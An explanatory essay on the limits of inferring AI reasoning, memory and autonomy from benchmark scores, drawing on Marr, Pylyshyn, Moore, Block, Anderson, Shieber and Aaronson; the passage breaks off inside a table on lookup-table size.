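# What benchmark scores can and cannot show about how an AI system reasons, persists and acts on its own

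## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems, puzzles or errands on a simulated computer. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a new product, and customers, journalists and governments use them as a guide to what the product can do. Many readers also treat a high score as evidence that the system reasons, that it can keep pursuing a goal through a long task, or that it can act without supervision. Researchers disagree about how well scores support these conclusions. The disagreement is older than the benchmarks, and much of its vocabulary comes from linguistics and cognitive science.

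### How a score is made

A benchmark usually tests a *system*, which consists of a model and a harness. The *model* is the trained neural network, which receives text or images and produces an output. The *harness* is the software around the model. It assembles the prompt, provides tools such as a web browser, stores notes, and calls the model repeatedly until the job ends. A question-and-answer test needs hardly any harness, but a test that requires dozens of actions in a row needs much more. Most scores for AI agents therefore measure the whole system, and a better harness can raise the score even when the model stays the same.

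A scoring rule then turns each attempt into a number. Often the benchmark is a list of questions with stored answers that serve as the ground truth, as *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) describes. Under a pass-or-fail rule, task *i* earns *sᵢ* = 1 or *sᵢ* = 0, and the aggregate score over *N* tasks is the average:

*S* = (*s₁* + *s₂* + … + *s_N*) / *N*

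Averaging discards information about which problems a system solved. Suppose a benchmark on reasoning about time has 120 problems in date arithmetic and 80 questions about the order of events in a story. One system solves all the arithmetic problems and 20 of the story questions, while another solves half the arithmetic problems and every story question. Both score 70%, so someone who sees only the score can't tell them apart.

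A benchmark score also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) generates problems about time at controlled levels of difficulty for "large reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. At the hardest level, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters fell to 20.5% and 29.5% on its measure of correct reasoning. An average weighted towards the easier levels would have been higher for both models.

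### From score to competence

Someone who says "it got 90% on a reasoning test, so it can reason, so it must work through the steps as we do, so it must have a working memory" has drawn three inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. The first goes from a score to a competence, the second from the competence to a mechanism, and the third from the mechanism to an architecture.

*Performance* is what a system does on a test, and *competence* is the general ability the test is meant to measure. The terms come from linguistics. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's unconscious knowledge of a language from their use of it. For example, English grammar permits the sentence "The letter that the clerk that the minister hired lost resurfaced," but most readers trip over it. A linguist who accepts Chomsky's distinction attributes the difficulty to working memory rather than to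 the reader's knowledge of grammar. Not every linguist accepts the distinction. Some argue that what Chomsky called competence grows out of use, and others that "performance" became a catch-all for whatever the theory could not explain.

An artificial system may fail a test because something in the test gets in the way of an ability it has, or it may succeed without the ability. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026), a proposal for evaluating artificial systems, takes this point from the psychologist Chaz Firestone. It also draws on a definition by Harding and Sharadin, by which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The success must not be a coincidence, which rules out memorised answers and tricks that exploit the test. A single score does not establish reliability across conditions, so the paper calls for a battery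 of varied tasks.

Some benchmark builders claim less for their scores than readers infer from them. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* describes its scores as observed performance rather than competence. In educational and psychological testing, how well a test measures the ability it is named after is called its *construct validity*.

### From competence to mechanism

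Even if a system really can add, how it adds is a further question. A *mechanism* is the causal process by which a particular system produces its outputs. Mechanisms are usually described using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982) for any machine that processes information. The computational level is what the machine computes, here the sum of two numbers. The algorithmic level is how it represents the numbers and the steps it follows, such as adding decimal columns and carrying. The implementation level is its physical form, whether neurons, gears or silicon.

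Marr arrived at this scheme because he was disappointed with his own field. In the book's opening chapter, *The Philosophy and the Approach*, he complained that studies of nerve cells and of perception described behaviour without explaining it. He asked readers to suppose that someone found a cell that fires only when a person sees their grandmother. We would know that the cell exists, but not why it exists or how it could be built from simpler cells.

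The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction for comparing two systems. They are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm on the same basic operations. For example, a computer and a schoolchild can produce identical sums, but Pylyshyn notes in *What is Cognitive Science?* that the computer uses binary arithmetic and special-purpose operations that no school teaches for sums on paper.

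Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, map the distinction onto Marr's scheme, with weak equivalence as agreement at the computational level and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence as agreement at the algorithmic level. (They think his standard is too strict for comparing brains with computers and use "strong equivalence" for a looser one of their own.) Their example is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's behaviour on tasks outside that training better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still matched people's choices when testers removed the instructions or made them misleading. Richardson and his co-authors infer that Centaur does not use what the instructions mean, and credit it with weak equivalence at most.

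Evidence about an algorithm can include more than its outputs. Psychologists, for example, also time their subjects and ask them how they reached an answer. Whether that is enough to identify the algorithm is contested. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that no such evidence can decide between computational models of the mind unless the types of state in a model correspond to types of brain state.

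### From mechanism to architecture

An *architecture* consists of the parts of a model or system, how they connect, and what state they can carry forward. Pylyshyn defines a computer's architecture as its basic operations and the way it encodes, stores and retrieves information. He gives the example of a desk calculator. If it takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, the cause is its algorithm. If it gets the last digit of a long answer wrong, the cause is the size of its storage registers, which is part of its architecture. Two calculators made of different physical parts could share that limit.

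A regular pattern in a system's behaviour may not come from its architecture. Pylyshyn imagines a sealed box that emits electrical pulses. A double spike usually comes before a single one, but the order flips after a certain longer pattern. An observer could write a program that reproduces this perfectly and still learn almost nothing about the box. The box is sending English words in Morse code. The double spike stands for *i*, the single for *e* and the longer pattern for *c*, so the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sends German or French, the regularity disappears with no change to the wiring. Changing the content without changing the machine is therefore one way to find out whether a regularity comes from the architecture.

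Benchmark papers sometimes skip that step. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* concludes that "the base architecture is a critical factor" after finding that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters came close to a Qwen model with 14 billion as the problems got harder. But Llama and Qwen models are both transformers, the standard network design behind language models, and their makers trained them on different data, so the gap in scores could come from the training. The paper also credits Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini with "strong architectural stability", although Anthropic and OpenAI have not published those architectures.

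The word "architecture" can also mislead, because it can refer to the model or to the whole system. Suppose a model keeps nothing between calls, and a user tells it on Monday that an invoice is due on the 14th. The call leaves the network unchanged, so when the user asks for the due date on Tuesday, the model can't supply it. If the same model runs in a harness that adds a note to a text file after each call and pastes the file into the prompt before the next one, the system answers correctly on Tuesday. "Its architecture has no memory from one day to the next" is true of the model but false of the system. A good score on a memory test would belong to the system, because deleting the file would remove the memory.

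Richardson and colleagues would still not credit the note-keeping system with changing through practice the way people do. On their account, a memory file only gives the appearance of that kind of change.

### Reasoning, persistence and autonomy

These three words cause trouble when they stand for a general impression of intelligence. Each can have a meaning that a tester can check.

*Reasoning* is drawing a conclusion that follows from the information given but is not stated in it. In Pylyshyn's example, John is married to either Mary or Susan, and he is not married to Susan, so he is married to Mary. The inference is valid for any names, so a tester can swap in unfamiliar ones, which should not change the form of the answer. The tester can also rule out Mary instead of Susan, which should reverse the answer. A system that passes has shown an ability, but it could have used any of several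 algorithms. Richardson and colleagues describe the steps a reasoning model writes out as at best a partial and unreliable record of the computation, so those steps do not establish which algorithm it used.

*Persistence* is carrying information, goals or commitments forward across steps, sessions or interruptions. Evaluators can test it by giving the system a fact or commitment early on, interrupting it, and checking what it does later without a reminder. *Temporal reasoning* is a different ability, which includes both working out order, duration and dates and keeping track of a situation as it changes. A system might correctly calculate that 90 days after 3 March is 1 June but, by the next session, have lost track of its promise to send a report on 1 June.

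*Autonomy* is choosing and carrying out actions without human direction at each step. It comes in degrees, and a tester can count how often a person had to step in and record who chose each action. Testers need to measure separately how a system behaves under a *constraint* (a deadline, a budget, a rule or a limit on its authority), because a system can finish a long job unaided by breaking a rule. Meertens and colleagues treat sensitivity to constraints as a separate ability called "agentive awareness", which is identifying, evaluating and adjusting one's own actions in light of what the environment and other agents allow.

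### The disputed claim and the case against it

Critics of benchmarks hold that scores measure competence at tasks, not temporal reasoning or behaviour under constraint. They can accept that the scores are accurate and the systems very capable. They argue that the usual test puts everything the system needs into one prompt and ends with the answer, so the system never has to remember a commitment or respect a limit. Even a perfect score on such a test would not show whether it could do either.

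Adding time or a constraint to the tasks does not automatically fix this. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a study of how benchmarks represent organisational work, considers a task in which an agent must get someone else's approval. If the benchmark reports only overall success, the score cannot show whether a failing agent mishandled the approval or could not do the rest of the job. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026) questions how existing benchmarks sort their items into temporal arithmetic and temporal semantics, meaning the understanding of order and duration in language. If each label describes a coherent ability, training a model on one task should at least improve it on other tasks with the same label, and the paper sets out to test whether it does. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) followed three families of models whose newer members mostly scored higher, and concluded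 that the gains do not necessarily reflect reasoning ability that generalises.

The opposing view, that sufficiently demanding behaviour is good evidence, starts with Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

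Turing's defence of the game rests on follow-up questions. He pointed out that examiners already use oral tests to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why "a summer's day" should not be "a spring day". The writer replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the writer says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the writer answers that the phrase means a typical one. Turing thought nobody would attribute such satisfactory and sustained answers to "an easy contrivance", such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

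Applied to benchmarks, the argument is that hard and varied tasks rule out simpler explanations one by one, until competence is the best explanation left. The best-known challenge to that final inference is the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table. Unlike Turing's examiner, who chooses each question in light of the last answer, a benchmark fixes its questions in advance.

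Turing's claim was also narrower than it can sound. He acknowledged a "very strong" objection, that a machine might think very differently from a man and so lose the game. He replied that we need not worry about this if a machine did play well. Failing the game would therefore prove little, and a machine could pass without working the way a human mind does. Richardson and colleagues classify the game as a test of weak equivalence only, and much in Turing's paper agrees with them. He argued that a single digital computer, with enough storage and speed, could be programmed to mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, and that an interrogator would be unable to tell the two apart.

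## Why the same answers can come from different mechanisms

If one machine can mimic another, as Turing argued, then someone who sees only the replies cannot tell which machine produced them. Since the 1950s, researchers in automata theory, philosophy, psychology and statistics have developed this observation into arguments with explicit premises. Some of these arguments are theorems, and others depend on a judgement that critics reject.

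### Moore's unknown machine

In 1956 Edward F. Moore studied the problem for a very simple kind of device called a *finite-state machine*. Such a machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it to a new state according to a fixed rule, and it produces outputs as it runs. Moore asked whether an engineer who didn't know a machine's states or its rule could work out which machine it was by experiment, if all they could do was feed in inputs and record outputs.

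Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have given exactly the same results, although some further experiment would tell them apart. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) applies this result to physics and explains why it holds. A rule that the engineer infers from the observations might be the complete rule of a small machine or one part of a larger machine's rule.

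It is easy to build a rival machine that a given experiment cannot distinguish from the original. Suppose the original has *n* states and the engineer's longest run applies *k* inputs. The rival contains a copy of the original and a counter that tracks the number of inputs. It gives the same outputs as the original for the first *k* inputs, then a different output at input *k* + 1. The rival needs at most *n* × (*k* + 1) states, which is finite, so it belongs to the class of machines the engineer has to consider.

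For example, suppose an engineer presses a button on a box 1,000 times and the box's lamp stays dark. The box might have a single state and never light up, or it might have 1,001 states and light up on the next press. One more press would distinguish between these two boxes, but it wouldn't rule out a third that lights up on press 1,002. Testing many identical boxes at once doesn't help, because they could all require more presses than the longest test included.

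The proof assumes that the engineer sees only inputs and outputs, that the experiment ends, and that rival machines can be any size. An engineer who knows that the machine has fewer than 1,001 states can rule out the box with the long counter, and arguments from limited storage start from this kind of knowledge. Observation is still useful under the theorem. Fields points out that a finite experiment can establish a lower bound on the number of states in a system, but not an upper bound.

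Fields also says that the theorem still lets researchers build a model from their observations and test it with new experiments, but they can't treat the model as complete. He gives the example of an observer whose only instrument is a Geiger counter. A cobalt source one metre away and a caesium source four times as strong but two metres away both typically produce a reading of 3. An observer who could also measure distance or direction might distinguish them. Similarly, equal aggregate scores don't show whether two systems use the same mechanism.

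### Block's table of conversations

If the engineer keeps testing, Moore's rival machine eventually behaves differently from the original. Ned Block wanted a machine that would never do so within the limits of the test, so that he could draw a conclusion about intelligence from it.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against defining intelligence by conversational behavior, but he first strengthened the definition. He thought a test that relies on human judges was too easy to pass by trickery. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block's revised version therefore has no judges. It defines intelligence, or at least the conversational kind, as the capacity to give a sensible sequence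 of replies to any sequence of remarks.

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because English has a finite number of words.
2. A very large team, given enough time and money, could in principle list every such conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible.
3. A machine that stored this list could reply sensibly to anything. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next sentence. It then repeats the search with the longer opening.
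4. This machine is not intelligent.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, which depends in part on how a system produces its replies.

Block calls the view in step 5 *psychologism*. It excludes only certain ways of producing behaviour, such as looking everything up, so an intelligent being need not think as humans do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but turn out to process information very differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

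Most of the dispute is about step 4. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun in advance. One objection is that this applies to every program. Block replies that a machine equipped with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people built it. He also denies that he is giving "intelligence" a new meaning. Suppose Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. We would stop calling Jones a genius once we found out, so our ordinary concept already allows that a performance can mislead.

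In *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributed this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processing. If he is right, the example is no argument against judging minds by behaviour, and he thought it supports a version of behaviourism. Block had tried to head off some replies of this kind. He answered the objection that a stored list could not discuss the latest news by saying that a person can be intelligent without knowing any news, like a Robinson Crusoe. He also argued that the same method could control a robot that sees. An intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver a finite number of possible dot pictures, so programmers could in principle list every sequence of pictures it might see in a given time and store a response to each. Ben-Yami's reply is strongest against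 the machine that only types and would need more argument to work against this robot.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes step 4 by questioning whether the machine must be unintelligent. He first shows that the table would have to store a time for every character as well as the character itself. Block says the programmers might base the replies on his Aunt Bertha. She would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a judge would become suspicious if both answers arrived at the same speed. A table that stored these times could reproduce the response times that psychologists rely on, as well as the answers.

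McDermott then asks where the table comes from. He assumes that cognitive science may one day produce a computational model of the human mind, at least apart from conscious experience. Programmers already have automatic methods for rewriting a program into a faster one that does the same job. Such methods, applied far enough, could turn the model of a mind into a table of its responses, without a team of writers having to think of them. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the original program with beliefs and thoughts should also credit the optimised version with them, since it would have the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan. He concludes only that we can't dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

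A defender of Block can answer that the thinking took place while the table was being filled, and that the finished table only repeats the results. McDermott thinks the defender is looking for intelligence in the wrong place, in the small program that does the searching rather than in the table as a whole. The two sides disagree about what counts as intelligent, but not about mechanism. McDermott's original program computes its reply and the table retrieves one, so the program and the table are weakly but not strongly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense, whoever is right about intelligence.

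Block's table is far too large to build, but a table for a fixed benchmark could be small. A system could get a perfect score on a 200-question benchmark with 200 stored answers.

### Anderson's mimicking theories

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, when they debated how mental images work. Some thought that a person who pictures a chessboard uses a representation with the spatial layout of a picture. Others thought the person uses *propositions*, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as that the knight attacks the king. Both sides ran experiments meant to settle the debate.

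Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural experiments could not settle how mental images are represented. A representation does nothing until some process operates on it, so an experiment always tests the two together. Anderson credits this premise to Pylyshyn, who drew different conclusions from it. Two theories with different representations can make the same predictions if their processes differ in a way that compensates.

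His proof describes a theory of the mind as three operations. The mind encodes a stimulus as an internal representation *I*, transforms it by some process *T*, and decodes the result into a response. Now take a rival theory with a different kind of representation, and let *f* be a translation that turns each representation in the original theory into one in the rival. The translation has to keep every distinction that the original makes, and a computer has to be able to reverse it. The rival then encodes each stimulus as *f*(*I*) and uses the process

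*T*′ = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f* ⁻¹

which means: translate back, transform as the original does, and translate forward again. Applied to *f*(*I*), this gives *f*(*T*(*I*)), which is the translation of what the original theory would have produced. To respond, the rival translates back once more and decodes as before. Every stimulus leads to the same response in both theories, and the rival's steps match the original's one for one.

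Anderson applied this to the finding that people take longer to decide that two objects have the same shape the further one is rotated from the other, as though they were turning a picture in their heads. In his imagery model of how people recognise a tilted letter R, the mind stores the letter as a grid of ones and zeros and turns the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright. In his propositional model, the mind stores a description of the letter's lines, their lengths and their angles, and changes the angles by the same small amount at each step. Both models take longer for a larger rotation because it requires more steps.

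Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that propositions should make a half-turn especially easy, since the mind could just swap "left" for "right". Anderson replied that nothing in a picture requires gradual rotation either. A computer can rotate a grid by 180 degrees as easily as by one degree. Both the picture model and the propositional model therefore need an added rule that turns must be gradual.

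Frederick Hayes-Roth, one of two critics who replied in 1979, challenged the proof of mimicry. He argued that a rival that translates back, transforms and translates forward does more work than the theory it copies, so it should be slower or use more of some other resource. Anderson had anticipated the timing problem. In his proof he assumed that the rival could run its operations fast enough to keep up, because nobody knew enough about the brain to rule that out. He added that real cases usually allow a shorter route than the full translation, as with the letter R, where the rival only has to change some angles. The objection therefore limits the general theorem more than it weakens the example. It would be much stronger with independent evidence of how fast the basic operations run.

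Pylyshyn, in *Validating Computational Models*, objected that matching behaviour is too low a standard. Someone who can freely adjust the process after each experiment can fit any result without explaining it. A good theory fixes the basic operations once and applies them to many tasks, so a result in one task restricts what the theory can predict in the next. The same requirement separates strong from weak equivalence. It gives researchers a reason to prefer one theory over another that predicts the same behaviour, but that reason comes from explanatory standards they bring to the data. Anderson conceded that simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice, and that decisive physiological evidence could settle whether a representation is pictorial.

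Anderson didn't think his result made theories untestable, either. Many models make different predictions, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes every other model that makes the same predictions. No model then fit the known results, and he thought psychologists should try to find one that did before worrying about its equivalents.

### The price of evidence about a mechanism

Moore and Anderson prove that rival mechanisms exist, but neither gives a way to calculate how much a particular experiment can reveal about a particular claim. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. It considers claims about how a network computes, for example that some measure of its internal feedback is above a given value. An experimenter runs trials and may at some point declare the claim established. The rule for doing so must ensure that, if the claim is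 false, the probability of ever declaring it established is at most α.

Their central quantity is the *information distance*, written D*. It measures how far the actual mechanism is from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false, as seen through the experiment. Write θ for the actual mechanism, θ′ for one that falsifies the claim, and P for the probabilities of the outcomes when the experimenter takes action *a*. Then

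D*(θ) = max over *w* of [ inf over θ′ of Σₐ *w*ₐ KL( Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one trial gives for θ over θ′ when θ is true. The weights *w* are the shares of trials given to each action. The formula finds the rival that is hardest to distinguish from θ ("inf" stands for infimum, the greatest lower bound) and then the mix of actions that best distinguishes it.

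He and colleagues prove that any rule that is certain to establish a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. The reasoning is short. The rule declares the claim with probability 1 when θ is the mechanism and with probability at most α when θ′ is. Outcomes that separate two possibilities this well must carry at least log(1/α) units of evidence on average, and against the hardest rivals a trial supplies no more than D*.

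With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. If D* is 0.01, roughly the information distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time, the experimenter needs at least about 300 trials on average. If D* is 0.001, the minimum rises to about 3,000. He and colleagues show that an experimenter can approach the minimum as α becomes very small, but at α = 0.05 one set of their simulations needed 8 to 14 times as many trials.

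If D* is zero, that kind of experiment can never settle the claim. However many trials they run, experimenters who keep within the error limit will declare the claim, when it is true, with probability at most α. At α = 0.05, they could do as well by ignoring the data and declaring the claim at random 5% of the time.

He and colleagues build a pair of small networks for which this happens. One is *recurrent*, meaning that its units feed back into each other. Each of its four units reads the other three and switches on, with some errors, when an odd number of them are active. The other is a *feed-forward* chain, in which signals travel only one way and each unit imperfectly copies the one before it. The experimenter sets an input unit, waits for two updates and reads an output unit. In both networks the output matches the input about 57.8% of the time, whatever state the other units started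 in. For an experiment that uses only this input and output, D* is zero for any claim that is true of the recurrent network and false of the chain.

This pair is equivalent only at a delay of two updates, and a tester who reads the same outputs after one or three can tell them apart. But He and colleagues also prove that such a twin exists for any delay of *T* updates and any recurrent network of *n* on-off units that update together, each with its own probabilities given the previous state. The twin has *T* + 1 layers of *n* units each, and no signal travels backwards. The tester sets the bottom layer to the starting state. Each unit in every higher layer follows the same rule as its counterpart in the recurrent network, but reads the layer below. The first layer above the bottom therefore has the same probabilities as the recurrent network after one update, the next layer matches it after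 two, and the top layer matches it after *T*, when the tester reads the output. For example, a recurrent network with four units has a twin with 44 units at a delay of ten updates.

The twin needs more units for every extra update, much as Moore's rival machine needs a longer counter for every extra input. In both cases the builder has to know when the experiment will end.

Consciousness scientists call this construction the *unfolding argument*. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a measure of how far a system's causal powers depend on the connections between its parts. This measure is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network in the example and zero for any feed-forward network. According to the theory, two systems could therefore behave identically while only one of them is conscious, so He and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone cannot decide between such implementations,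 although other evidence might.

An experimenter may need only a little of that other evidence. If the experimenter also records a single unit inside the network, about 17 trials give expected odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network. Recording all four units gives the same odds in about four trials. He and colleagues have applied the same method to the internal circuits of language models.

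### How far the results reach

A perfect benchmark score cannot prove which algorithm a system used if every possible algorithm remains a candidate. Making the benchmark longer doesn't change this, because for any finite list of tasks, another algorithm gives the same answers on the list but different answers on other tasks. The same applies to claims about architecture, such as that a network must contain feedback because it passed a test.

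Scores still carry some information about mechanism. If the engineer's lamp had come on at every third press, the box could not have had just one or two states. Similarly, a benchmark can rule out a proposed mechanism if the system passes a task that the mechanism would fail. With enough trials, a claim with a positive D* can be settled to any chosen error level above zero, though the error never reaches exactly zero.

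D* depends on which rivals the tester must consider, because the hardest rival in the class sets its value. If the tester has an independent reason to exclude that rival, D* can rise from zero to a value that makes the question practical to test. For example, someone who presses a button 1,000 times and sees no light would not seriously expect the box to contain a counter set to 1,001, although Moore's theorem allows it. To justify dismissing the counter, the tester needs a reason to think that it is unlikely or that the box has no room for it.

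## What performance reveals when memory, size and time are limited

A tester who knows that the box has at most 1,000 states can find out whether its lamp will ever light. Each press takes the box either to a new state or back to an earlier one, and once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same sequence. If the lamp hasn't lit after 1,000 presses, the box has been through every state it can reach, so the lamp will never light.

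### Identifying a machine of known size

Moore turned this kind of reasoning into a positive result. An engineer who sees only inputs and outputs can identify a finite-state machine under three conditions, which Yannakakis, in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, lists as follows:

- The engineer knows a maximum number of states.
- Every state can be reached from every other state.
- No state is redundant, so for any two states some sequence of inputs produces different outputs.

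The first condition rules out alternative machines with long counters. Without the second, an early input might permanently cut the machine off from some of its states, and the engineer would never see them. Without the third, two machines could have different internal states but behave identically forever.

For a given set of inputs and outputs, there are finitely many machines below the maximum size, so the engineer can list them all, pairing each with every state it might currently be in, and work by elimination. The engineer repeatedly finds two entries that would respond differently to some sequence of inputs, tries that sequence, and crosses out every entry inconsistent with the outputs. Each test removes at least one entry, so the process ends. The remaining entries would respond alike to any further input, so under the second and third conditions they describe the same machine in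 the same state.

If the engineer doesn't know a maximum size for the machine, no general method can identify it. *Automata, experiments with*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, adds that many machines of unknown size can still be identified.

Identification can still take far too long. Yannakakis gives the example of a machine built like a combination lock, which behaves unusually only after one sequence of inputs. With *d* possible inputs and *n* states, the engineer may have to try *d*ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. A lock with ten digits and seven states has a million combinations, and one with 21 states has 10²⁰.

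Checking a specific hypothesis takes much less testing. Suppose the engineer has a diagram of the machine, knows that the real one has no more states than the diagram, and has a working reset button. A test whose length grows in proportion to *dn*³ can then confirm that the two match. But if the real machine might have *k* extra states, the test must be longer by a factor of *d*ᵏ, because the extra states could contain a lock. What a test can establish therefore depends heavily on how well the tester can bound the system's size.

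### Shieber's statistical proof

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) agrees with Block that a table of conversations is logically possible, so passing a conversation test can't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a test can rule out such a table with a tiny chance of error if the machine has to fit inside the universe.

He borrows the idea of an *interactive proof* from computer science. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one, scrambles the positions of its dots, shows Peter the result and asks which network she picked. If the structures differ and Peter can tell them apart, he always answers correctly. If they are the same, the scrambled copy contains no clue and he has to guess. His chance of guessing correctly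 *k* times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ. By repeating the test, Victoria can make her chance of being fooled as small as she likes, though she never obtains a proof in the traditional sense.

Shieber's argument about conversation has two steps. The first goes from a sample to a general capacity. Say that a machine has the capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks, including the ones nobody tries. A judge draws *k* sequences at random and passes the machine if it handles more than three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is less than

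*e*^(−*k*/16)

For 100 sequences this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. The formula assumes that the judge draws the sequences independently and uniformly from the whole space. A benchmark's author usually does neither, so a high score supports a conclusion only about the kind of question the author sampled.

The second step infers the size of the table from the capacity. Answers to a sample of conversations take up little room, but a table that covers half of all possible conversations soon becomes enormous, because their number grows exponentially with their length. To find out when the table would no longer fit in the universe, Shieber assumes that storing a bit takes at least a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the scale at which physicists expect space to fluctuate. The accessible universe could then hold 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰.

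The number 10²⁰⁰ is about 2⁶⁶⁴. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, or five per word, so if the universe could hold 10²⁰⁰ bits, a table for conversations of about 140 words would not fit in it. People speak that many words in less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a table for 800-word conversations would be too large.

Block had anticipated an objection about size, and replied that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so the whole table could fit in a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that, under current physics, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. That limit lowers Shieber's estimate to about 10¹²⁰ bits, and a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that leaves out gravity gives 10⁹⁰.

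A table also has to deliver its answers on time. A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), accounts for the time signals need to travel from distant parts of the table, since they can't move faster than light. A table as large as the universe could cover 36.6 seconds of conversation if signals took no time to reach the judge, but only about 27 seconds at the speed of light. A table one mile in radius, holding a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could cover 5.6 seconds.

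Shieber claims only to have answered Block. His argument excludes a machine that has memorised its replies, but another argument might still show that a compact machine could pass without intelligence. Shieber's argument also depends on conditions that benchmarks often break, such as the machine not knowing the questions in advance. He compares a test that breaks this condition to a "cooked demo", in which the presenter asks only what the program can handle. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can't tell such a test from an honest one.

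The bound must also cover everything the machine can consult. Shieber gives a six-line program that plays Jones's chess trick on two judges at once, passing each one's messages to the other. The program sounds human because each judge is reading messages written by the other. Similarly, we can learn little from a model's size about a system whose harness can search the web.

### Aaronson on what the size of the table shows

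In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) uses the same table in a different argument, against the physicist Roger Penrose, who claimed that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Aaronson assumes that two people would exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one was convinced the other was conscious. A table covering every such exchange would be finite, so a computer could in principle follow it. Anyone who thinks computers can't pass the test must therefore argue that they would need too much time, memory or code.

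*Computational complexity theory* studies how these needs grow with the size of a problem. It mainly distinguishes polynomial growth, such as *n*², from exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. Aaronson compares this distinction to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence that every program that passes must also grow exponentially, as Penrose could have claimed, and little hope of a proof either way.

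Aaronson is more cautious about what a compact program would show. John Searle argued that a program could converse in Chinese without understanding it. Some of his critics say that any program small enough to exist would need concepts and an ability to reason to converse that well. The computer scientist Hector Levesque makes a similar argument about adding twenty ten-digit numbers. Looking up the answer would require a book with 10²⁰⁰ entries. A short book of instructions would also work, but only because it explains how to add. Aaronson finds the general argument extremely interesting, but he does not conclude that a compact program would be sentient while a table with the same behaviour would not.

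A claim about how a system works is easier to defend than a claim about whether it is sentient. For example, if a system is too small to store all the answers but still gives them reliably, it must work out at least some of them.

### A worked example: the parity of a string of bits

The *parity* of a string of 0s and 1s is odd if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and even otherwise. A machine can find it by reading the string from left to right and flipping a switch at every 1. The switch is a single bit of state, however long the string is.

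A lookup table needs a separate entry for every string. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length *n*, which is about a million at *n* = 20 and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ at *n* = 300. The length at which the lookup table no longer fits depends on how much storage is available. In the table below, each answer takes one bit, and the last column gives the length in English words at Shieber's rate of five bits per word.

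| Store | Capacity in bits | Shortest strings whose parity table won't fit | Equivalent in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 44 bits | 9 words |
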